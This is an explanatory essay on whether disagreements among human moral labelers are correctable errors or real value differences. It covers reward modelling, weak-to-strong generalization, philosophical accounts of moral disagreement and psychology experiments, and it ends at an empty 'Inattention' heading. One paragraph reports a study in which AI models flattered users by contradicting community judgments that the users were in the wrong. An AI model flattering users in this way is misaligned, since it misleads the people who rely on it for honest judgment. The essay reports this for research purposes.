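# Correctable errors and value disagreement in human moral labels

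## What are moral labels, and why does it matter whether labelers err or disagree?

A moral label is a person's recorded verdict on a moral question about a case, a text or the output of an AI system. For example, someone might read a request to a chatbot and mark how harmful it is, or read about a quarrel at a wedding and say who behaved badly. The people who give these verdicts, called labelers, are often paid through a crowdsourcing site and sometimes do it for free on an internet forum. Companies train AI systems on these labels and researchers score finished systems against them, so a fault in the labels can affect both a system and the test used to evaluate it.

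Labelers often give different verdicts on the same case. Some have made a correctable error, which is a label they would withdraw after getting the facts right, paying attention, or seeing the same case in another order or wording. Others are expressing a value disagreement, which is a difference that remains when all labelers have the same facts, read the question the same way, pay the same attention and see the same wording. Philosophers have made stricter distinctions, but these working definitions already separate two kinds of difference that look the same when only the verdicts are recorded.

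### Where moral labels come from

Harm ratings are the most direct case. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people online and had each rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top. Labelers used their own values and judgment to rate the rest. Ratings varied most from the middle of the scale upward, on requests such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, so their data are useful for studying how people differ on hard requests but don't show how often people disagree about everyday ones.

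In a comparison, a labeler sees two AI answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Only part of that choice is moral, because it also covers accuracy, length and tone as well as whether the assistant should have helped at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give an example from MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 comparisons. A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer supplies some, and the other says there are none. A labeler who chooses between them is making a moral judgment, even if the instructions don't call it one.

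Researchers get most of their verdicts on everyday conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute from their own lives and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (2020) combines 626,714 of these verdicts on 32,766 stories and gives each story a label distribution, which is the share of labelers who gave each answer to an item. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) covers 684,360 comments on 22,451 posts from six months of the forum, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses more than 7 million verdicts.

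Researchers also use the forum as an answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models' responses contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases, which Cheng and colleagues count as flattery. They chose posts with a clear consensus, which protects the key against individual slips but not against a shared bias, an error that many labelers make in the same direction and that averaging therefore does not remove. Labelers would share a bias if, for example, many of them imagined the absent party's motives too kindly.

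### From many labels to one reward

Companies put comparison labels to work through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Its usual form goes by the name Bradley-Terry:

P(A > B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, P(A > B) is the probability that a labeler prefers A, and the logistic function converts any number to a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, using the model in place of the labelers.

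When several labelers have judged the same pair, the standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, is to keep the majority's choice and drop the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer A. If the model trains on all 100 labels, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(60/40), about 0.4, which the formula converts back to 60%. If it trains only on the single label "A", a larger lead always fits better, so that item sets no limit on the lead.

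In practice, keeping every label helped less than one would hope. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with and without every label, and both scored the preferred response higher by a similar margin on contested pairs as on pairs where labelers agreed. Contested pairs are also common. They made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, another public collection, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

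Majority labels from small panels are unreliable. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026) the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time. On about half the pairs, then, the experts have no majority, and their combined label depends on the tie-breaking rule the analyst picks. Adding a third labeler makes ties rarer but doesn't make the result much easier to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may come from a real difference over the line between offensive and hateful, or from one person misreading the post.

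### Noise or information

Majority voting makes sense on the view that each item has a true label and labelers occasionally get it wrong, because enough votes cancel out the mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace this view to the early decades of language technology, when experts labeled parts of speech or proper names and researchers treated any disagreement as a mistake. The view lasted well beyond that period. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites work from 2009 that still treats disagreement mainly as noise or error.

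The view fitted less well as researchers moved on to sentiment, hate speech and humor. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank named the alternative "human label variation", meaning plausible differences between labels. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views cannot all hold. It is easy to accept that conflicting views about humor can all hold, but saying the same of moral verdicts is a substantive claim, since a person who calls an act wrong usually thinks that anyone who denies it has missed something.

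*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) expresses the contrast in symbols. In the older model, item j has a single true value, μ_j, and every label is that value plus some error. In the later model, each labeler i has a separate true value for the item, μ_ij, which is the label that person believes is correct. Averaging over labelers approaches the truth in the older model, but in the later one it approaches the mean of their views, which may not match anyone's view. Both models still include slips, which people can overlook when they focus on variation between labelers.

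Xu and colleagues go further, wanting developers to preserve variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), though they grant that separating it from error is still a practical problem. They cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that error plays a small part. Zhang and colleagues read contested comparisons and found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This figure applies poorly to moral labels. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and safety in 16%, and safety did not come up in the HelpSteer2 sample. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes by reading the pairs, which cannot show whether a given labeler would have stood by the choice.

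In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who favor majority voting and pluralists both wrongly assume that a label expresses a preference. Some labels, they argue, are non-attitudes, answers given by people who have no view on the question. When they dropped the most self-inconsistent labelers from the PluriHarms ratings, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend a good deal on which labelers are included, but not that the dropped labelers were the mistaken ones.

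### One case with both kinds in it

Suppose a patient is dying in pain, and a nurse who knows this tells the family that the patient feels nothing. A hundred labelers judge whether the nurse did wrong, and 60 answer "wrong" while 40 answer "not wrong". Of the 60, 6 misread the case, perhaps thinking the nurse was covering up a medical mistake. Of the 40, 12 misread it, perhaps thinking the nurse believed the patient felt nothing, and another 8 answered without paying attention. That makes 26 correctable errors and leaves 74 considered verdicts.

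| | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 60 | 40 |
| Misread the case | 6 | 12 |
| Inattentive | 0 | 8 |
| Considered verdicts | 54 | 20 |
| After correction (estimate) | about 73 | about 27 |

If the 26 would otherwise split as the other 74 did, 54 to 20, then about 19 of them would say "wrong" and 7 "not wrong", and correction would move the result to about 73 against 27. Rereading the case would not change the answers of the remaining 27, who understand the facts and think that sparing the family mattered more than telling them the truth. This estimate assumes that both groups would split the same way, but people who misread a case may differ in outlook from people who read it carefully. The corrected result could lie anywhere from 80–20, if all 26 said "wrong", to 54–46, if all 26 said "not wrong".

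The majority label is "wrong" whether 60%, 73% or 54% of labelers choose it, so it would not show the correction. Hiring more labelers would not help either. Of the 26 errors, 20 are on the "not wrong" side, so they do not cancel out, and a thousand similar labelers would still split about 600 to 400. A developer could also make the opposite mistake of treating the rise from 60% to 73% as progress toward the truth and pushing on toward 100%. Past 73%, the developer would be overruling considered views while calling it error correction.

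### Can a model do better than its labelers?

Hopes that machines can improve on human labels owe much to an experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) were worried about future systems whose work people could not check. They had no such systems to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Separately, they trained the same strong model on correct answers to find the best performance it could reach.

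Weak-to-strong generalization means that a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that this happens because a strong model has already learned many tasks well from its earlier training on text, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task is meant. The stronger model may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and how far it does so seems to depend on how easy they are to imitate.

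To measure the gain, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the gap between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the trained student closes:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 80% right, the student 90% and the ceiling model 95%, then PGR is 10/15, or 0.67. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. On 22 language data sets, four of them about ethics, PGR often exceeded 0.5 for the largest students. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 0.1. Of the three kinds of task Burns and colleagues tried, this one is the closest to the contested labels described above, but they do not attribute the low figure to disagreement among labelers, and it could have other causes.

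PGR scores have since risen steeply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026) that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a new set of chat comparisons and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' better methods gave a gain too small to tell from noise when tried on a larger model with Anthropic's production training system.

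The weak, student and ceiling scores all presuppose a correct answer, because each counts matches with an answer key. Burns and colleagues point out that no key will exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Moral questions have a different difficulty, because the key usually consists of other people's labels. The ethics data sets come from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which aimed at widespread moral judgments and excluded cases with low agreement. Wen and colleagues drew part of their test from HelpSteer2, whose original release also left out the pairs on which labelers disagreed most. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a problem for reward models generally: when a prompt has several acceptable answers, it is unclear what the pooled labels measure.

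A different panel of labelers can change PGR even when the models stay the same. Suppose the test behind the invented scores has 100 items, and well-informed labelers disagree over values on five of them. The key follows the majority. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model agree with the majority on all five, while the student agrees with the minority. If a different panel then reverses the key on those five items, the student's score rises to 95, the weak supervisor's falls to 75 and the ceiling model's falls to 90, so PGR rises from 0.67 to 1.33.

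The first question is how reliably anyone can separate correctable errors from value disagreements, since a real data set would contain only the nurse's 60 and 40 and wouldn't record who misread what. The second is what a stronger model can gain on each. Where labelers have erred, there is a better answer that they would themselves accept, and a model might find it before they do. Where they hold different values, a model can perhaps learn to predict the 73 and the 27 accurately, but it is much less clear what improving on their answers would mean.

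## When is a moral label a mistake rather than a different value?

The invented case of the nurse who lied to a dying patient's family included the labelers' reasons, so it was easy to tell which labelers were mistaken and which held different values. Philosophers have tried to make the same distinction in real disputes since at least the 1940s. They have defined it clearly, but they still argue about whether anyone has found a disagreement purely about values.

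### Belief and attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the distinction its best-known form in *Facts and Values* (1963), which separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other opposes or favors less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. Stevenson's example is two men planning dinner, one of whom wants to eat at a restaurant the other dislikes.

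Two people who dispute whether most voters will favor a new tax disagree in belief, but they may share the same attitude toward the tax. Similarly, when instructions ask whether most people would find a joke offensive, a labeler can answer incorrectly whatever he thinks of the joke himself.

Moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union says that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company says that it ought not. They may disagree about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but Stevenson thinks that their difference in attitude governs the argument. It determines which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were much lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this as irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude. The difference in attitude also determines when the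 argument ends. The union will stop arguing if the company comes to favor the raise, even if they still disagree about the cost of living, but neither side will think the matter settled if they agree on every fact raised and still want different wages.

Attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child, for example, stops wanting to touch a live coal after coming to believe that it burns. Evidence can therefore settle a dispute about values, but only by changing beliefs that in turn change attitudes, and people usually cannot know beforehand whether this will happen. Stevenson thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, reason without error and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. He declined to say how likely this was.

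Stevenson's scheme fits labelers imperfectly, because they usually work alone and never try to change one another's minds. Two conflicting labels may reflect opposed attitudes, but because the labelers never argue, they don't find out which beliefs their judgments depend on.

### Disagreement that survives the facts

Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, explains what it would take to show that Stevenson's possibility is real. He calls a disagreement fundamental if it would remain even when both sides agreed perfectly about the properties of the thing they were judging. Many dramatic differences may not be fundamental. Suppose one society approves of children killing their parents at a certain age or stage of feebleness, and another strongly disapproves. Both may accept that children should do whatever is best for their parents in the long run, but disagree about whether the killing is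 necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife.

Brandt saw two obstacles to finding a case that passes. The first is showing that both sides are judging the same act, since theft may not be the same thing in societies with different systems of property. An investigator can rule out such differences by asking in the abstract, but then the person answering may not understand the question. The second is showing that the two appraisals conflict. If a Navajo feels no guilt about an act that an outsider calls wrong, it is unclear whether the two disagree. It is even unclear whether the Navajo language has an expression that means "morally wrong".

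A labeling task partly removes the problem that people may be judging different acts, because every labeler reads the same text. But readers fill in what the text leaves out. One labeler may imagine that the nurse's family had begged not to hear bad news, and another that the family was about to decide on treatment. The two labelers are then judging somewhat different acts, and someone reading their labels can't tell.

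In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the answers. Considered judgments are the ones people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. These conditions are attractive for labels because one can apply them without knowing which verdict is right. However, a judgment that fails them may still be correct. A labeler who hesitates over the nurse may understand both sides better than one who answers at once, and discarding hesitant labels would lose that person's view. Rawls's conditions also don't quite cover the temptation to rush when a worker is paid a fixed sum per item, whichever verdict they give.

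### Three standards of error

People who call a label mistaken may be using any of three standards. A label is an error by the labeler's own standard if the labeler would take it back. This standard assumes the least, and the obvious way to apply it is to ask the labeler again. A label is an error by the factual standard if it depends on a false belief about something other than morality, such as what the nurse knew. This assumes that someone else may know the facts better than the labeler does. A label is an error by the moral standard if the verdict itself is false, which assumes that moral questions have true answers.

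The standards can give different results for the same label. The table applies them to four labelers who judge the nurse, supposing for the sake of argument that the lie was wrong.

| Labeler | Own standard | Factual standard | Moral standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "not wrong", thinking the nurse believed the patient felt nothing; changes to "wrong" on rereading | Error | Error | Error |
| Says "not wrong" for the same reason; insists on this reading when shown the text | No retraction | Error | Error |
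| Says "wrong", thinking the nurse was hiding a medical mistake; changes to "not wrong" on rereading | Error | Error | Correct |
| Says "not wrong", knows the facts, and puts mercy above honesty | No error | No error | Error |

The test for a correctable error combines the labeler's own standard with the factual one. A label is a correctable error if the labeler, judging by their own values, would change it after getting the facts right. The stubborn reader in the second row may therefore have made a correctable error, since he might change his verdict if he believed the facts. Asking him again would never reveal the error, because he refuses to believe them. Correcting an error can also move a label away from moral truth. The labeler in the third row gave the right verdict for a bad reason, and correcting the reason produced a wrong verdict.

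Neither the labeler's own standard nor the factual one requires a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments mean and whether any of them are true. Stevenson thought that people make moral judgments mainly to influence one another's attitudes, and that science alone could not settle those judgments. Moral realists think that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Stevenson and the realists can still agree that a labeler has misread a sentence, and can ask what that labeler would say after reading it properly.

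Mistakes are harder to separate from value differences if moral words are defined in factual terms, as some philosophers define them. Brandt gives the example of someone who thinks that "right" means contributing at least as much to the happiness of sentient creatures as any alternative. On this definition, the labelers who put mercy first and those who put honesty first disagree about a fact, which is which choice leads to more happiness. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by correcting only mistakes about what everyone involved already counts as a fact, such as the nurse's knowledge or the patient's pain.

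A realist may add that a value disagreement also contains an error. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, argues that disagreement over whether types of action are right or wrong does not undermine realism about such judgments. If Enoch is right, either the people who excuse the nurse or the people who condemn the nurse can be mistaken, even if both groups read the story carefully. Brandt notes that someone can accept that values conflict fundamentally and still think that every moral question has one correct answer. Concluding that neither side is mistaken also takes further argument. *William Frankena on Relativism* points out that a difference in people's principles is not enough to show that none of those principles can be justified over the others. Calling something a value disagreement therefore leaves open whether one side is right. A realist who wants to correct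 the mistaken side needs a moral argument, because the labels show only how many people are on each side.

### Cases that blur the line

Some people hold factual beliefs because of their values. Suppose a chatbot explains how users of an illegal drug can lower their risk of an overdose, and a labeler marks the answer harmful because she falsely believes that such advice leads more people to take the drug. If she would change the label on learning that the belief is false, she has made a correctable error. But perhaps she believes it because she disapproves of drug use, and would find another reason for the same label if she lost this one. Correcting the belief would then not change the label, because the label never depended on it.

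She might also reject the evidence. A purely factual dispute can outlast all the evidence, as Melchior (2023) shows in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*. A creationist believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old because of the Bible, and a scientist believes that it is several billion years old because of scientific evidence. They cannot settle the matter because they have no source that both accept. In Melchior's variations of the case, they could agree if the creationist accepted that a particular geological method could override the Bible, or if both trusted a religious leader who was also a trained geologist. The persistence of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that it concerns values.

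Labelers may also understand the word "harmful" differently. If one takes it to mean "likely to lead to injury" and another "likely to upset someone", they may give opposite labels to the drug advice while agreeing about how dangerous and how upsetting it is. This looks like a dispute about words, and asking the two questions separately would resolve it. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, discuss R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who calls people good for collecting no scalps and cannibals who call people good for collecting many. If each side's "good" simply meant what that side applies it to, the two would not be disagreeing, which is hard to believe.

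The same problem affects the simple view that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Jane's claim that eating meat is wrong and Eric's claim that it is permitted could both be true. Stevenson's distinction explains why Jane and Eric would still disagree, since their attitudes conflict.

People can also disagree about which meaning a word should have. Plunkett and Sundell, with Alexis Burgess, treat such disputes as negotiations over the best use of a word in a given context, and think they can matter a good deal. Rast, in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, considers that account incomplete but also tries to explain how people who attach different criteria to "good" can have more than a verbal dispute. Separating the two senses of "harmful" may therefore not resolve a disagreement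 between labelers. If they then agree, they had only read the question differently. If one insists that the chatbot should refuse anything upsetting and the other that it should refuse only what is dangerous, they were using the word to express a value disagreement.

Labels from people without a settled view are harder to classify. A person who has never thought about whether kind lies are acceptable may choose "wrong" only because an answer is required. If she chooses "not wrong" the next day, she has taken the label back, but neither answer misreported her view, because she had none. Such non-attitudes look like value disagreements when they conflict with other people's labels and like errors when they conflict with the same person's later ones, but classifying them as either would wrongly assume that the person has a view.

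Thick terms such as "cruel" describe and evaluate at once. A thin term such as "wrong" condemns an act without describing it much, but "cruel" also implies that someone caused suffering callously or on purpose. A labeler who declines to call a harsh joke cruel may doubt that it hurt anyone, or he may think that the target deserved it. A developer could ask about the hurt and the blame separately, but philosophers dispute whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can always be separated. If deciding what counts as callous already takes moral judgment, there is no purely factual question on which the developer could correct the labeler. Enoch sets thick concepts aside and defends realism only about thin judgments. Companies can't do the same when they write instructions for labelers, because they often want labelers to apply words such as "abusive" and "degrading".

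### Has anyone found a pure value disagreement?

Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona to look for a moral disagreement that did not rest on different factual beliefs. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, and found none. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he tentatively concluded that the difference was in basic attitudes. By 1967 he reported that most social scientists believed societies have some fundamental moral differences but agree considerably on matters such as homicide and cruelty, where a society might not survive without shared rules.

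The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that studies like this show less than they seem to, because investigators generalize from a few informants and may mistake a dominant group's views for the whole society's. Much of the meaning of what people do and say also depends on the situation, so an outsider who has ruled out the obvious factual explanations may have missed one that any insider would see. This objection is hard to answer fully because nobody can list every belief that affects how people treat a bird.

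More recent arguments concern cultures of honor, in which a man is expected to answer an insult with force. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced the one in the American South to herding. Herders can lose their whole livelihood to thieves, so a reputation for violence protects them. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) describe the research behind the idea, including studies that found the South more violent than the North and Midwest and others that found farmers more cooperative than herders. In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who admitted to having killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. This regional difference did not appear when the applicant had stolen cars instead.

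Doris and Stich (2005) want philosophers to settle such questions with systematic research instead of guesswork. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, their chapter argues, against leading realists, that some rational moral disagreement would remain even under ideal conditions. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later used cultures of honor in an argument against moral realism. The employers' letters seem hard to explain by a misunderstanding, since everyone read the same confession, but the employers may have filled in missing details differently, much as labelers do. For example, an employer might assume that a man who ignores such a taunt will face worse. That is a factual belief relevant to the verdict, and the experiment did not control for it.

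Critics have answered in opposite ways. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the explanation of honor as a way to deter thieves and describes it as a set of rules for competing over prestige. On this view, honor norms differ more from liberal ones, which helps Doris and Plakias in one respect, but the paper concludes that there may be several sound sets of values and that realists can accept this. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* denies that the gap is so deep. It follows David Hume in tracing moral differences to shared principles of human nature, and contends that skeptics have not found a single case that cannot be explained this way.

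That contention still leaves room for value disagreement. Everyone who judged the nurse may care about both honesty and mercy, and so share their principles in Hume's sense, but weigh the two differently. If the difference in weights remains after everyone has the same facts, it is a value disagreement. But Brandt's and Moody-Adams's difficulties also apply to labels. A researcher can show that a disagreement remained after particular corrections, but there may always be another relevant belief that nobody thought to check.

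### Idealized judges and their limits

Both the labeler's own standard and the factual one depend on what people would say under better conditions. Some philosophers use this idea to explain what is right or valuable. On ideal-observer accounts, an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial person would disapprove of it. On full-information accounts, something is valuable for a person if that person would value it knowing all the relevant facts. An ideal-observer account could give all labelers the same standard if all ideal observers agree, while a full-information account gives each labeler a separate one.

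Brandt considers how far such a method could resolve moral disagreements. Suppose the only reasonable way to correct a moral judgment is to show people that they would judge differently if they were impartial and vividly informed. Suppose also that some people regard equality of welfare as a basic right while others are indifferent to it, and that both groups have the same beliefs about what equality is and what it would lead to. If they are already impartial, more information probably won't change their views, and the method cannot settle their dispute. Brandt accepts this conclusion only cautiously.

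Stevenson raises a different objection to defining "good" as what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. Under this definition, once people had the facts, they could decide what is good by counting votes. A person with aristocratic views could reply that the majority's approval, however well informed, has nothing to do with goodness. Stevenson concludes that the definition assumes democratic ideals. Someone who polls well-informed labelers and calls the majority's answer correct faces the same objection.

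There are also several ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. Suppose a labeler is undecided about the nurse. She could first read accounts by people who discovered years later that a hospital had lied to them, and then accounts by people who were grateful for such a lie, or she could read them in the opposite order. She would end up with the same information, but what she read first might shape how she took the rest, and so change her verdict. Even with all the information, she would still have to decide how much weight to give each set of accounts. A person who could take in every relevant fact might also have a mind so unlike hers that it is unclear why its verdict should count as hers.

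Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure. If the labeler chooses according to her present values, she may be torn, for instance between wanting consistent principles and trusting her reactions to particular cases, and she could also be mistaken about the procedure. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, because one must already have idealized her to know what that self would choose. Requiring her to approve of the procedure afterward does not help, since a process that turned her into a strict believer in honesty would probably also leave her glad to have gone through it.

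Defenders can reply that reasonable procedures may all lead to roughly the same verdicts, or that some vagueness is tolerable. They may be right about many cases, since most people would condemn gratuitous torture however one informed them. The objection is strongest for contested cases, where small differences in procedure could change the result, and weak against modest corrections. Nearly all labelers already accept that their verdict should depend on what the story says, so a developer can ask them to reread it without a theory of the ideal judge. But a developer who goes on to make them more empathetic or more consistent is increasingly choosing the answer for them.

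### Labelers as stand-ins, witnesses or legislators

What counts as an error also depends on why a company asks people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, labelers apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they supply independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. A label given as evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, such as that an answer is harmful, and they may act on that belief, whereas a label given with authority is a direct reason to act, whether or not they agree with it.

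The labeler marked the advice about overdoses "harmful", and the grounds for calling that label an error depend on her role.

| Her role | When "harmful" is an error | Who or what can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have called the answer harmless | The designers |
| Evidence about facts | The answer does not lead to harm | Research on the effects of such advice |
| Evidence about a community | The community does not regard the answer as harmful | A representative survey |
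| Authority | "Harmful" is not a reasonable view of the answer | Nobody, merely by disagreeing with her |

In the extension role, designers can overrule her even if she has every fact right and would never withdraw the label, so a value disagreement with them counts as an error. In the authority role, the same disagreement is part of what they asked her for. The row about a community needs qualifying, because Coyne describes two ways to supply that evidence. If she is reporting what others think, she can be wrong about them. If she is one member of a representative sample, her own view is the evidence, and she can be wrong only by misreporting it. A misclick would be a fault in any of the roles, although in the extension role nobody would have reason to correct one that matched the designers' view.

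Coyne argues that companies should choose their quality checks to suit the labelers' role. Testing labelers against the designers' answers makes sense for extension. Measuring how often labelers agree with each other makes sense for extension and for evidence about facts, where everyone is aiming at the same target, but little sense for authority or for evidence about a community, where labelers can be expected to differ. When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, they wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their answers as a soft cutoff for choosing labelers. Coyne counts this as extension. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne counts as evidence. A cutoff like OpenAI's removes both careless workers and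 careful ones whose values differ from the designers', and the agreement score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Many instructions leave the labeler's role unclear. InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeler could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal judgment. If labelers answer different questions, their labels will conflict even if they all share the same values and none has misread the case. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. It would also make labelers who share the same values appear to disagree about them.

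Coyne recommends choosing the role of labels separately for each quality a company wants judged, such as accuracy or offensiveness. Labels can serve as evidence about facts when a question has an answer independent of what anyone believes, such as whether a dose is safe. They can serve as evidence about a community when its own standards settle the question, such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks that either extension or authority can be suitable but evidence cannot. This last rule raises the metaethical question of whether there are moral facts, which did not arise when labels were checked against the labeler's own standard or against the facts of the case. A realist could say that the nurse's lie was either wrong or not, so labels might still be evidence about it, while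 someone who shares Stevenson's view would say that there is no such fact for labels to be evidence of.

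## How much do wrong facts, inattention, order and wording change moral labels?

Psychologists have studied all four causes of correctable error in much the same way. They change one thing about a case, or about the conditions in which people judge it, and compare the verdicts. Most participants are students or online workers reading short invented stories, so the experiments are fairly similar to a labeling job. The main difference is that many of the stories are about whom to save from death, which labelers seldom decide.

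### Wrong facts

Two parents may disagree about smacking because one thinks it teaches children to behave and the other thinks it teaches them to hit. Psychologists call such beliefs informational assumptions, and *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) examined their role in moral disagreement. If moral labels depend on these beliefs, correcting a false one should change the label. *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?* (Rampy, 2015) describes a rival view, that people judge automatically and supply the beliefs afterward as justification. On that view, correcting the belief would not change the label.

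Rampy ran two studies to compare these views. In the first, American political conservatives and liberals filled in a questionnaire about what matters morally while imagining themselves in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the second, they read about the government of the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara violating a minority's rights. Neither group's judgments differed significantly between versions. Rampy counts this in favor of automatic verdicts, but it is weak evidence. Changing the country is an indirect way to change what people believe, and someone who thinks such violations are equally wrong everywhere had no reason to answer differently.

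Other researchers have found that beliefs do affect moral judgments. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, argue that American liberals and conservatives both condemn what they see as harmful but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to harm. Across eight studies, these assumptions about vulnerability helped explain political disagreement on issues including abortion, immigration, pollution and policing. Changing people's assumptions experimentally also changed their moral judgments.

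It is less clear that anyone in these studies had a fact wrong. A developer could look up how often police officers are injured at work, but not whether a sacred object can be a victim. Womick and colleagues treat harm as something people perceive intuitively, not as something objectively present or absent. Different beliefs about harm can therefore explain a disagreement without showing which side made an error.

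Labelers may also reject the facts that a case gives them. In a well-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex, and the text makes clear that nobody is harmed. Many people condemn the pair but seem unable to justify their judgment, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Three studies in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* found that participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. After accounting for these beliefs and participants' moral standards, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about 0. Asking a labeler with these doubts to reread the story would probably not help, because she understood it but finds it unrealistic.

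Extra facts can change people's answer to one moral question but not to another. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), participants considered sacrificing one person to save several, and only some read a scenario giving the factual background. The background did not affect whether they judged the sacrifice acceptable, but it made them more likely to choose it. The paper attributes this to the scenario making it more believable that the sacrifice would work and that there was no other way to save the group.

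New information can also change a verdict without correcting an error in it. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that people's moral judgments shifted when they learned how common a behavior was, though less for harm than for fairness. Suppose a labeler thinks that hardly anyone underreports tips to the tax office, learns that many people do, and softens her verdict. She did have a fact wrong, but if she believes on reflection that an act is no less wrong for being common, she should withdraw the new label.

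The timing of a fact may matter as much as its content. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (2020) points out that earlier studies gave people the context before they judged. Someone who has already judged may cling to that judgment, pay less attention to information that contradicts it, or adjust too little. According to *Imaginative Thought* (2026), a review of research on imagination, most people tend to resist changing a moral judgment even when given opposing reasons. So if a developer corrects labelers' factual errors after they have labeled and counts how many change their labels, the count will probably underestimate how much those errors affected the labels.

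### Inattention

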